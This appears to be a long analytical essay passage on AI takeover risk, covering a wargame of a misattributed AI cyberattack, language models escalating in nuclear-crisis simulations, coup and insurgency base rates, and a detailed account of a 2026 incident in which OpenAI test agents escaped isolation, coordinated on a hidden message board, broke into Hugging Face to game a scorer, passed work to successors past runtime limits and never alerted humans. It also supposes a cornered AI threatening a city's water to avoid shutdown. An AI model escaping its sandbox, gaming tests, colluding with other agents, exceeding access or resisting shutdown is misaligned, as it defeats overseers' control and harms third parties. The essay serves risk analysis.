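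The participants wanted very different responses depending on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they thought the United States would have to work with China immediately to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading. They couldn't mobilise against China and seek its close cooperation at the same time. Uncertainty about further attacks also pushed them towards more aggressive responses.

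In the second turn, set a week later, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through computer systems around the world and were taking over factories, and nobody knew their goals. Many participants doubted that existing capabilities would be enough, and RAND reports that they thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so widely. They wanted a detailed plan, backup systems for critical infrastructure, and a way to shut down only the most dangerous machines. All four groups said a back channel to China set up in advance would help. Participants also worried that other states would take advantage of the crisis, which could lead to war even if everyone correctly blamed the AI.

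The exercise shows why misattribution would be dangerous, but not how likely it is to cause a war. RAND designed it to find out what information and plans officials would need, so the participants started without a prepared plan or a quick way to trace the attack. They still identified some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating suspect data centres and protecting military communications. These steps might give investigators more time.

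A war would also take several mistakes in a row. Suppose there is a 20% chance that officials blame a rival state for an AI's attack, a 25% chance that they then retaliate with force, and a 40% chance that the retaliation leads to a major war. The attack would then have a 2% chance (0.20 × 0.25 × 0.40) of ending in a major war.

### AI advice in a nuclear crisis

Officials might rely on other AI systems for advice during such a crisis. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI models could still shape the assessments and options that leaders see. The researchers tested eight models on many versions of 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In scenarios about escalation, the models chose to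 threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model, and most of these were threats. When the researchers put the same question to a model five times, it gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases. An official could therefore get different advice by asking the same question again.

Accidents can make matters worse. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. The simulation sometimes replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and the opponent could not tell that this was an accident. In two games, an accident turned an already extreme choice by GPT-5.2 into all-out nuclear war. Opponents de-escalated only 25% of the time in response to nuclear threats and strikes.

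These models played fictional leaders in a game, and newer models have since surpassed them, so the results are a poor guide to what a real government would do. They are better evidence that hurried officials shouldn't rely on a single AI recommendation. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) notes that leaders in a crisis often need to slow events down so tempers can cool. That would be hard while an AI's attack was under way.

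### A cornered system

An AI that expects people to delete it has little to lose, and it might do great damage even with no hope of winning. For example, it could black out a city to delay its shutdown, or wreck the computers people were using to trace it.

Payne's games offer a rough parallel. GPT-5.2 was cautious in games without a deadline, where its median peak was 175 (nuclear posturing) on an escalation scale that ran up to 1,000. In games with a deadline, the median was 900, higher than a threat of strategic nuclear attack. None of the three models ever used any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering, even when losing badly. The deadline games differed from the others in more than their deadlines, and a model playing a desperate leader isn't itself facing deletion. Still, a system that is cautious when it has plenty of time may not be when it is about to lose.

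Destruction won't always help a cornered AI. Suppose it threatens to poison a city's water unless people leave it running, and they start shutting it down anyway. Carrying out the threat then gains it nothing, unless it wants people to believe later threats from its surviving copies. People can reduce the danger by cutting off the AI's access to dangerous equipment before they confront it, or by offering to store its weights instead of deleting them.

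### A weaker society afterwards

*Converging Risks*, a report by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), treats risk as threat multiplied by vulnerability multiplied by consequence. Containing an AI reduces the threat, but the struggle may increase the other two. A country might use up its spare electrical transformers and exhaust its security staff, and many people might stop believing official warnings. If the threat falls by half while vulnerability and consequence each rise by half, the risk is 12.5% higher than before the struggle (0.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 1.125). The next disaster might not involve AI, since a hurricane or a new virus would also do more harm.

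This effect may be temporary. A country could end up with better backup systems than it had before if it had five years to rebuild, but not if it had five weeks. Several episodes in quick succession are therefore more dangerous than the same number spread over decades.

### Emergency powers that outlast the emergency

A government trying to find every copy of an AI might search private computers, monitor networks and take over data centres. The same powers would help it find its critics. Leaders could keep extending a state of emergency because nobody can prove that the last copy is gone. In two runs of Robot Insurgency, participants raised concerns about security and civil rights when they discussed building shutdown switches into large numbers of networked products.

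Some experts expect AI to strengthen authoritarian government. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 that asked about the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that two of them would become authoritarian by 2040. Forecasters who expected more such cases argued that AI would make surveillance, censorship and repression easier. The forecast covers every possible cause, so it doesn't show how often emergency powers would be to blame.

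If a few people gained permanent control this way, nearly everyone else would lose their influence over the future, even though no AI had any power left. Premise 5 would be false, because it concerns power-seeking by AI systems, but most people might be no better off than if it were true. Such a regime might not last, because rulers have always needed soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse to obey. Their refusal would matter less if obedient AI systems did the same work.

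### Confidence from a lucky success

A successful containment can make people less careful, even if the AI failed only because all its copies were on one company's machines. Twenty successes in a row could not by themselves rule out a risk of nearly 14% per episode, though they would look like proof that the safeguards work. If each episode had a 14% chance of ending in disaster, there would still be about a 5% chance of containing all 20 (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05).

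Misplaced confidence does harm when people act on it. Suppose a company is willing to accept one serious failure a year, and each new use of its AI has a 1% chance of causing one. It should approve no more than 100 new uses a year. If its managers conclude from a run of successes that the chance is only 0.1%, they will approve 1,000 and get about ten failures a year instead of one.

### Mass death and permanent disempowerment

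A war could kill hundreds of millions of people and still leave the survivors in charge, while an AI could take permanent control without killing anyone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also treats the escalation from a local failure to a global catastrophe, and from there to an existential one, as two separate steps.

| Outcome | Deaths | Do nearly all people permanently lose their influence? | How far humanity could recover |
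|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack that people contain | Perhaps dozens or thousands | No | Almost fully, within years |
| Nuclear war after misplaced blame | Possibly hundreds of millions or more | Not from the war alone | Probably, but over decades or centuries |
| Lasting rule by a few people | Possibly few | Only if nobody can ever remove them | Possible while the rulers depend on others |
| AI takeover that spares people | Possibly none | Yes, if it is permanent | Not at all, if it is permanent |
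| Extinction | Everyone | Yes | Not at all |

Forecasters often define a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years, which would now mean over 800 million people. Humanity could probably recover from losses on that scale. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, and the population took more than a century to recover, but the survivors kept most of their institutions and skills. A nuclear war could be harder to recover from, because it would also destroy industry, and smoke from burning cities could ruin harvests on other continents. A badly weakened humanity might also be easier for another AI to overpower, perhaps permanently.

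### Forecasts of catastrophe and of extinction

In the 2026 survey, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe on this scale at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The estimates were much higher if AI progressed rapidly enough to match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030.

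Those questions were about mass death, not extinction. The institute had asked about both in a 2022 tournament with 169 forecasters, which it and Rose Hadshar summarised. For the tournament, the institute counted a fall in the world's population to below 5,000 as extinction.

| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, experts in 2026, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
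| AI catastrophe, experts in 2026, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AI catastrophe, experts in 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction, experts in 2022 | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters in 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI extinction, superforecasters in 2022 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

In 2022, the experts' estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was a quarter of their estimate for an AI catastrophe. For the superforecasters, the ratio was less than a fifth. Both groups therefore expected most AI catastrophes to leave survivors. Some forecasters argued that millions of people live in very remote places, and that an AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill them. Others replied that an AI might need to succeed only once.

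These forecasters underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which the superforecasters had given only a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. That suggests their forecasts of danger by 2030 were too low, but it doesn't show which group to trust about 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found almost no correlation between people's short-term accuracy and their views on long-term risk.

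None of these figures measures permanent disempowerment. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a single probability for extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports AI models' answers to much the same question, but those answers probably echo published surveys like that one.

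Public statements also mix up these outcomes. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) criticises the habit of reducing the whole subject to one made-up number, and quotes Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) reports AI researcher Paul Christiano's warning of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control, which could happen without anyone dying.

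### Twenty contained episodes

Even a small risk adds up if people have to contain misaligned AI again and again. Suppose each contained episode has a 2% chance of leading to a wider disaster, as in the example of the mistaken war. If there are 20 episodes and each is independent of the others, the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 0.33, or about 33%.

The 2% is invented, and the experts' forecasts imply a lower figure for the largest disasters. The median expert in the 2026 survey gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. With catastrophe at 2%, only about one in thirty futures with such an event would also include a catastrophe. If each of those futures had 20 such events, the risk per event would be about 0.16%. But the 0.16% covers only disasters that kill over 10% of humanity, and many terrible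 wars would kill fewer.

The assumption of independence is also doubtful. People may learn from each episode and make the next one safer, or each one may leave them weaker. They may also not know how dangerous these episodes are. Every case in the table starts from the same 2% risk.

| What happens to the risk | Chance of at least one wider disaster |
|---|---|
| It stays at 2% for all 20 episodes | 33% |
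| It falls by a fifth after each episode | 9% |
| It rises by a tenth after each episode | 70% |
| It is either 4% every time or zero every time, with equal odds | 28% |
| It stays at 2%, but people halt AI development after five episodes | 10% |

If the risk starts at 2% and falls by a fifth after each episode, the total stays below 10% however many episodes there are. Correction can make even a long series of failures fairly safe, but only if people keep improving their defences. A single round of reforms that cut the risk from 2% to 1% per episode would still leave an 18% chance of disaster over the next 20 episodes.

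The forecasters in the 2026 survey disagreed about how much people would learn. Some expected warning events to lead to protective rules before any disaster killed a tenth of humanity. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster AI progress would raise the risk by leaving less time to adapt. If the next episode begins before people have repaired the damage from the last one, the risk is more likely to rise than fall.

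## What failed coups, rebellions and insurgencies show

People have tried to seize power by force many hundreds of times. How often they failed depends heavily on which attempts one counts and how long a success has to last. If they usually failed, as many people think, that would be some reason to expect an AI's attempt to seize power to fail too.

### Coups

The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne compiled a standard list of coups in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011). They define a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the sitting chief executive. The definition doesn't require deaths, and most attempts are bloodless. It excludes popular uprisings, foreign invasions and leaders who give themselves extra powers.

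Powell and Thyne count a coup attempt as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, a threshold they admit is somewhat arbitrary. The Soviet officials who removed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days in 1991 failed by this definition. A general who ruled for eight days would count as a success, just like one who ruled for thirty years.

Of the 457 coup attempts found in 94 countries, 227 (49.7%) succeeded. The success rate was 56% in Asia, 52% in Africa, 48% in the Americas and 46% in the Middle East. It was 33% in Europe, but from only 12 attempts.

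Coups have become rarer since the 1960s. There were 12 successful ones in 1963 and another 12 in 1966. *Leadership Transitions and Survival* gives a total of 245 successes up to 2024, which suggests only about 18 in the 14 years after 2010. That figure is rough, because Powell and Thyne keep revising the data and expect substantial changes soon. The coups that people still attempted did not fail more often, however. Of the 18 attempts from 2003 to 2010, 12 succeeded. (Eighteen tosses of a fair coin would produce at least 12 heads about one time in eight, so this doesn't show that coups had become easier.)

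The dataset leaves out plots that never became overt attempts. In October 2000, for example, Haiti's government arrested eight senior police officers over an alleged plot, and nobody knows whether they would have gone through with it. Governments also invent plots to justify repression. When Powell and Thyne checked 14 earlier lists of coups, they rejected 167 entries because nobody had openly tried to take control.

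Those are good reasons to leave plots out of a dataset, but a plot that the authorities discover in time is the kind of failure people hope for with AI. If one plot failed in secret for every overt attempt, the success rate would fall from about 50% to 25%. If nine did, it would be 5%. The Cline Center's coup dataset has a category for conspiracies, but no dataset can include plots that nobody discovered.

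### Insurgencies

Insurgencies last longer and are usually fought by people outside the state. RAND's *How Insurgencies End* (2010), by Ben Connable and Martin Libicki, examined 89 of them. A second RAND study, *Paths to Victory* (2013), covered 71 that ended between 1944 and 2010. Its main analysis used 59 of these and counted each mixed outcome as a win for the side it favored.

| Cases | Challengers won | Government won | Other outcomes |
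|---|---|---|---|
| 457 coup attempts, 1950–2010 | 227 | 230 | None |
| 89 insurgencies, 2010 study | 26 | 28 | 19 mixed, 16 inconclusive or ongoing |
| 59 insurgencies, 2013 study | 31 | 28 | None |

The second study excluded 12 cases. In 11 of them, governments were fighting against the end of colonialism or apartheid, which the study calls the tide of history. Leaving these cases out probably makes governments' record look better than it was.

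Connable and Libicki nevertheless write that "most insurgencies fail". The table is consistent with this because it includes only insurgencies that had survived what they call the "proto" stage. It would leave out a dozen rebels whom the police arrested in their first month. According to one estimate they cite, the Latin American insurrections that copied Fidel Castro's Cuban revolution failed so completely that their names are lost.

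A government can lose to an established insurgency even when its forces are much larger. In 1958 the Cuban president, Fulgencio Batista, sent an army of 30,000 to 40,000 against Fidel Castro's force of perhaps 300 full-time fighters, and Castro had won by the end of the year. The median insurgency lasted ten years. RAND found that governments were more likely to win longer insurgencies, though the relationship was weak. This counts against the idea that rebels win simply by surviving.

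### Slave revolts

Rebels in slave revolts, like AIs attempting a takeover and unlike most coup plotters, already worked under the close control of the people they rose against. They also had little to lose. The comparison is only about the odds of success, not about who was in the right. Historians have no count of slave revolts as complete as the one for coups, but they know of hundreds of revolts and conspiracies, nearly all of which ended in defeat.

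Some failed slave revolts lasted for years. Spartacus and his followers beat several Roman armies before Crassus destroyed them in 71 BC, and the Zanj rebels held much of southern Iraq for over a decade in the ninth century. The revolts planned by Gabriel in Virginia in 1800 and Denmark Vesey in Charleston in 1822 never began, because enslaved people who knew of the plans warned white residents in time. In Jamaica, tens of thousands of enslaved people rose at the end of 1831, and the authorities crushed the revolt within weeks. But it helped persuade Britain's Parliament to abolish slavery two years later, so even a defeated revolt can change who holds power.

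Only one slave revolt, in Haiti, created a lasting independent state. The revolt began in 1791 in the French colony of Saint-Domingue, where enslaved people made up nearly nine-tenths of the population. France was in the middle of a revolution and was soon at war with Britain and Spain, which both intervened in the colony. Napoleon sent an army in 1802 to restore French control, but yellow fever killed much of it, and Haiti declared independence in 1804. In 1825 France sent warships and made Haiti agree to pay 150 million francs in compensation.

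A few groups won concessions but not victory. Jamaica's Maroons, who were escaped slaves and their descendants, fought the British from the mountains until the two sides signed treaties in 1739 and 1740. The Maroons kept land and governed themselves, and in return they agreed to help catch future runaways. The British shared power with rebels they could not defeat, and the arrangement lasted, but it harmed later runaways, who had no part in the agreement.

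### Why so many attempts fail

Plotters need other people to join them. Most officers want to be on the winning side of a coup, so each one does what he expects the rest to do. This is one reason plotters try to capture broadcasters: announcing that they have won may persuade others to join and help them win. Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, failed in 1962 because he couldn't win support throughout the military. A government can also fall very fast once people think it is losing. In March 1992, General Abdul Rashid Dostum and his militia changed sides in Afghanistan, which Connable and Libicki describe as a fatal blow to the regime.

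Recruiting people also makes leaks more likely, so a group small enough to keep its secret may be too small to win. If each member has a 3% chance of informing the authorities, a plot with 10 members stays secret about 74% of the time, but one with 100 members stays secret only about 5% of the time.

The state usually has reserves that the plotters don't control. On 29 August 2026, soldiers in Niger attacked a military base in the capital and moved towards the presidential palace and the national broadcaster. The fighting lasted several hours (allAfrica, *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers*, 2026). The government retook the base, reportedly with help from Russia's Africa Corps, and Algeria sent four fighter jets at Niger's request (*Niger Retakes Military Base After Failed Coup Attempt*, 2026). The mutineers had to defeat the troops in the city before reinforcements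 could arrive.

Holding power is harder than seizing it, because a new ruler needs soldiers, officials and taxpayers to keep cooperating. RAND's second study lists three consecutive wars in Afghanistan, which ended in 1992, 1996 and 2001, and the winners of each of the first two lost the next. Niger's junta took power in a coup in 2023 and was fighting its own soldiers three years later.

RAND found that in all 28 government victories, the government substantially reduced the rebels' supply of recruits, weapons, money, intelligence or safe havens, showed real commitment to winning, and adapted when the rebels changed tactics. No losing government did all three. By comparison, 23 of the 33 governments that combined escalating repression with collective punishment lost.

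### Whether one failed coup leads to another

A failed coup could make another more likely by showing that the ruler is vulnerable and leaving the plotters' grievances unresolved. *Niger's Failed Coup Reveals Junta Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes this risk in Niger, where the army suffered almost 2,000 casualties in 2025 and junior officers resented shortages and had little say over strategy. Arresting the mutineers did not address these problems, so prolonged insecurity could lead to further attempts.

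But a ruler also learns from a failed coup where the threats to him are. Timoneda, Escribà-Folch and Chin find that dictators quickly gain a lot of personal power after surviving one. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) finds that after a failed coup, dictators moderately increase their use of a common defensive measure, dividing the armed forces into separate units that can check one another.

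After crushing an attempted coup in 1980 with the help of East German advisers, Muammar Gaddafi armed loyal "revolutionary committees" in Libya and created overlapping paramilitary forces. These defences didn't prevent another coup attempt in 1993, though they may have helped to defeat it.

This research shows how rulers respond to a failed attempt more clearly than it shows whether failure makes another attempt more likely. Some countries have had many coups, including 23 in Bolivia between 1950 and 1984, but poverty or a divided army could cause repeated attempts without any one of them causing the next. The findings suggest that people would strengthen their defences after a failed AI takeover attempt, and that whoever led the response might end up with much more power.

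### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Daniel Kokotajlo, who put premise 5 at 95%, draws the opposite conclusion from history. His *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020) responds to the idea that an AI could take over only if it became stronger than the rest of the world combined. It describes three small forces that won enormous power without anything like that advantage.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, intending to conquer the Aztec empire, which had several million people. He took the emperor hostage in his own palace, was driven out of the capital with heavy losses, and captured it in 1521. Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He ambushed the emperor at a meeting, held him hostage, and later ruled through puppet emperors. Between 1506 and 1513, Afonso de Albuquerque captured strategic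 ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. He usually had about a thousand soldiers and sometimes faced enemies with more cannons and gunpowder than he had.

Kokotajlo thinks the conquerors' technology helped but wasn't overwhelming. He attributes much of their success to skill in strategy and diplomacy, which he suspects came from experience. The Spanish and Portuguese had conquered foreign peoples before, while the Aztecs and Incas had never met anyone like them. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he describes conquest as convincing people to obey. The conqueror can start small, because each victory brings new allies for the next battle. An AI might do the same with only a moderate advantage over its rivals and no miraculous weapons.

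One objection is that the forces weren't small. In the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, so Spaniards made up roughly 1% of his army. Arguably, the Aztecs' enemies overthrew them and a minor partner then took power. Kokotajlo would accept most of this, since winning allies is central to his account. But it means the example applies only to an AI that can find allies with their own armies and grievances.

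Some of Kokotajlo's readers raised another objection, that disease explained the conquests better than cunning did. Old World epidemics did kill a very large share of the people of the Americas, but Kokotajlo replies that smallpox struck Cortés's allies as well as his enemies, and reached the capital only after Cortés had held the emperor hostage and fled the city. Disease also played no part in Afonso's victories. The reply is weaker for Peru, where Pizarro arrived during a plague and a civil war. But Peru may still show that a small force can win when its opponents are in chaos, and an AI's opponents might be in chaos too.

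Three successes can't establish how often such attempts succeed. When asked about failures, Kokotajlo mentioned perhaps six to twelve expeditions that wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. Afonso failed to take Aden in 1513, so Portugal never gained full control of the Red Sea route. In Chile, the Mapuche killed the Spanish governor Pedro de Valdivia in 1553, and many of them stayed independent for about three centuries.

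The conquests also continued long after the famous battles. The Spanish didn't fully control Peru until 1572, and they lost almost all of their mainland American empire in the 1820s. Many people had died under their rule by then, but the disempowerment wasn't permanent.

### How an AI would differ from human rebels

An AI might avoid the problem of mistrust. Human plotters have to recruit people who could betray them, while copies of one model may already share the same aims and be able to predict one another's actions. The break-ins of July 2026 provide some direct evidence about how AI agents cooperate. But copies working on different tasks could have different aims. Investigators can also examine an AI more closely than police can examine a human conspirator. They can read its messages as it works, or restore the same copy a thousand times and question it differently each time, and a confession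 from one copy would tell them something about all the others.

An AI system might also plan better than human plotters. Some coups fail because the plotters misjudge who will join them or how quickly loyal troops will arrive, and a system that predicted people's behavior well would make fewer of these mistakes. The defenders might have equally good AI advice, but it would help them only if they could trust it.

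Human rebels get tired, hungry and frightened. RAND treats rising numbers of deserters, defectors and informers as signs that one side may be losing. An AI's copies might never desert, and if any copy can take a leader's place, killing or capturing the leader achieves little.

An AI would find it harder to gain legitimacy than a human coup leader would. A general who takes over a country already has soldiers who obey him, and most judges and tax collectors keep doing their jobs. Few people would feel obliged to obey an AI that had just seized power. The AI might get around this by ruling through a human, as Pizarro did through Inca puppets, or by advising one human faction against another. Kokotajlo imagines a war in which the side with AI advisers wins and the advisers gradually become that side's real rulers.

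Popular support may also matter less than tangible support, by which RAND means recruits, weapons, money and other practical help. Governments won 12 of the 14 cases in which they cut the rebels' tangible support but the rebels kept their popular support. They lost all three cases in which most people favoured the government but it failed to cut the rebels' tangible support. An AI that everybody hated could therefore remain dangerous as long as it had money, computing power and people to maintain its machines.

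Outside help may matter even more to an AI than to rebels. Rebels can grow food, live in forests and recruit their neighbours' children, but an AI needs chips and electricity that people now provide. In RAND's first study, 23 of the 26 winning insurgencies had a sanctuary where they could shelter from attack. Among insurgencies with a clear winner, those supported by a foreign state won about twice as often as they lost. Where the state withdrew its support completely, rebels won only once for every four losses. A government could play the same role for an AI by protecting its data centres in the hope of using the AI against a rival.

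An AI would start without established allies, which is where the comparison with the conquistadors is weakest. Cortés found cities that already hated the Aztecs and had armies ready to fight them. An AI could exploit the many rivalries between states and companies, but people would have more reason for caution than the Aztecs' enemies did, because they know the Spanish broke treaties with their own allies.

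### Choosing a base rate

Coups and established insurgencies succeed about 50% of the time. This base rate (how often something happens in similar cases) is not a good estimate of the probability of premise 5. Carlsmith put that probability at 40%, but the numbers are close only by coincidence. The coup figure is the chance of ruling one country for a week, while premise 5 concerns permanently disempowering nearly all of humanity. No human coup or rebellion has come close to that, but none has had an AI's advantages, so the historical rate of zero is not a good estimate either.

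The 50% success rate also depends on when plotters choose to act. Most people don't attempt a coup unless they think they have a reasonable chance, so the rate reflects their judgement and appetite for risk as well as the strength of governments. An AI might require better or worse odds before acting, and the human rate isn't evidence of which. The easily satisfied system in the earlier examples would act only if its chance of success was above 95%. If it judged its chances correctly, more than 95% of its attempts would succeed, although it might never make one. The ambitious system would act at any chance above 1% and might fail nearly every time.

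The rate for slave revolts has the same problem. Many rebels had so little to lose that they acted on very poor odds, and an AI expecting deletion might do the same. Their near-uniform defeat suggests that desperate and badly armed challengers usually lose. This is somewhat reassuring about weak AI systems that act too soon, but it is much weaker evidence about a system that can wait.

The comparisons within each dataset probably apply to AI better than the overall rates do. Challengers do worse when they lose their supplies, sanctuary or outside sponsor, and there are good reasons to expect the same of an AI. The record also suggests that starting small is poor evidence that a challenger will lose. Neither finding gives a number for premise 5.

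Even a very high failure rate would be little comfort if there were many attempts, because small risks add up. The danger is greater if a success would be permanent. Bolivia's successful coups were not final, because each new ruler could fall to the next coup. If an AI takeover were permanent, no later attempt could undo it, and the earlier failures would no longer matter. The planters of Saint-Domingue could have counted the defeat of the rebel leader François Makandal, whom they burned at the stake in 1758, as more evidence that revolts fail, but they kept control for only another 33 years before the revolt that ended it.

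## What the 2026 break-ins by AI agents show

Human conspiracies often fail because somebody informs on them. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and investigators found none that had alerted a human. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, but nobody had asked them to attack a real company.

Most of the evidence comes from two accounts published on 26 August. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) accompanied a longer technical report. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is an outside investigation by two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They analysed about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning, along with the messages the agents sent one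 another.

OpenAI set the scope of the investigators' work and could remove confidential material, though it didn't pay them. They looked almost entirely at 7 to 13 July, so they relied on OpenAI's account for most of what happened before and after that week. The three investigators also had far too much material to read themselves. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse it, and they couldn't rule out that the model had misled them.

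### How the attack unfolded

In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent has to break into a piece of software using one particular flaw. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation. About 95% of those that attacked Hugging Face were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Agents had been leaving messages for one another on an internal server since May, during the research model's training and earlier tests.

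| Date in 2026 | What happened | Did the outside investigators confirm it? |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first note asking other agents for help | No |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access | No |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the board, but they let the test continue | No |
| 4–6 July | The agents' activity crashes the server, and OpenAI rebuilds it, which erases the board | Only from OpenAI's statements |
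| 7–8 July | Tests resume, and agents set up a new board within about a day | Yes |
| 10–11 July | Agents find working login details for Hugging Face and break in | Yes |
| 12 July | Many agents, including the main coordinators, suddenly stop running | Yes |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the rest | Yes |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in | No |
| 19 July | Agents take control of part of OpenAI's research network, and staff start shutting down the test | No |
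| 20–21 July | OpenAI links its agents to the Hugging Face attack and says so publicly | No |

About 1,200 agents used the new board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. They ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and copied some private data and code. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says rogue AI agent attack hit other companies* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, agents also got into accounts on four other services. The break-ins were serious, but they caused far less than the trillion dollars of damage in premise 4.

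Anthropic has also reported agents that escaped their restrictions to cheat on tasks, and METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### Small aims and a large attack

The agents mainly seemed to be trying to find out how OpenAI would score the test. Wijk and colleagues had an AI classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, though they didn't have time to check its work in detail. It classified 97 as interested in the scoring program. This was the main motive for about 60, while about 30 were mainly looking for solutions or other agents' work. Lasting control over people was not among the motives it listed.

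The attack was also unnecessary. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers without completing the tasks, and they could have submitted those answers for full marks. Instead, they spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer because they wrongly believed it would also check how they had got the answers.

These results support the view that misaligned AI may have limited aims, but they also show that limited aims can give little protection. The agents showed instrumental convergence on a small scale. An agent whose only aim was to pass a test still had a reason to break into another company's computers. Of the 100 agents, 66 showed a broader interest in obtaining credentials or shared infrastructure. OpenAI adds that some stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting access and information that might be useful to the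 group.

The agents also had little to gain by following the rules. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of these may be impossible. These 198 make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so each was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other task. In the earlier formula for a takeover bid, an agent with an impossible task has a very low C, the value of cooperating. OpenAI now plans to reward agents for reporting a broken task or stopping safely, which would raise C without changing how much the agents want to pass.

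Agents that thought they had failed were more willing to take risks. Many believed the scorer would disqualify them because they had seen a correct answer too early. Other agents pressed them to try experiments that would probably ruin their chances but give the group useful information. One coordinator told an agent to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath", and the agent agreed because it thought its task was probably lost anyway. This fits the argument that an exposed AI has less to lose, although these agents were risking a test result and their remaining running time, not the model's permanent deletion.

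Limiting how long each agent could run didn't keep the project short either. The agent that started the main board gave its notes to another agent with the same task and a much larger budget, which then organised hundreds of others. Such limits therefore protect much less if agents can hand their work to a successor.

### Cooperation between isolated agents

Each agent was supposed to be cut off from the others and from the internet. If those limits had held, any gains would have stayed inside one virtual machine. Instead, one agent's discovery could reach hundreds of others within hours. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main attack took part in it.

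The agents divided up the work, assigned one another tasks and made rules for sharing equipment. In a random sample of 30 agents, Wijk and colleagues found that nine had received work that originally came from the same coordinator. The cooperation was often clumsy. Agents overwrote one another's files, ignored requests to wait and sometimes impersonated each other by mistake. Still, the investigators doubt that a single agent, even a long-running one, could have done some of what the group did.

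The break-ins are evidence against the idea that isolation and limited access will keep an AI's gains local. They don't show that rival AI systems would cooperate, since both models came from OpenAI and nearly all the attackers were copies of one of them. OpenAI thinks the habit of contacting other agents came from training in which the models were supposed to work together, so rivals' systems might not share it.

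A search of the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents did. If 700 human plotters each had a 3% chance of informing, as in the earlier example, the chance that none would inform would be less than one in a billion. Copies of a model may therefore be much less likely than people to inform on their accomplices.

Some agents stayed silent for ordinary reasons, such as thinking that reporting wasn't their task or that they had no way to reach a person. A simple reporting channel might have led a few of them to report. A few agents refused to take part on ethical grounds. One vetoed another's plan to email a researcher for access to data, and the other obeyed. But ethical doubts rarely changed what the agents did. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope and then reasoned, "However task impossible,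 peers doing it. We should continue."

### Why the first clean-up failed

People eventually stopped the agents, which is some evidence that AI power-seeking can be corrected. But OpenAI didn't stop the attack on Hugging Face, because it didn't know that its agents were responsible. Most of the important coordinators stopped running at about the same moment on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think something outside the agents stopped them, but don't know what. Hugging Face's staff shut out the others the next day.

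On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later it made contact again about stolen login details it had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face had already cancelled some of them because the attacker had used them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes this as the moment OpenAI learned that it was responsible. No government blamed a rival state for the attack, but it took nine days to connect the break-in to the company whose agents had carried it out.

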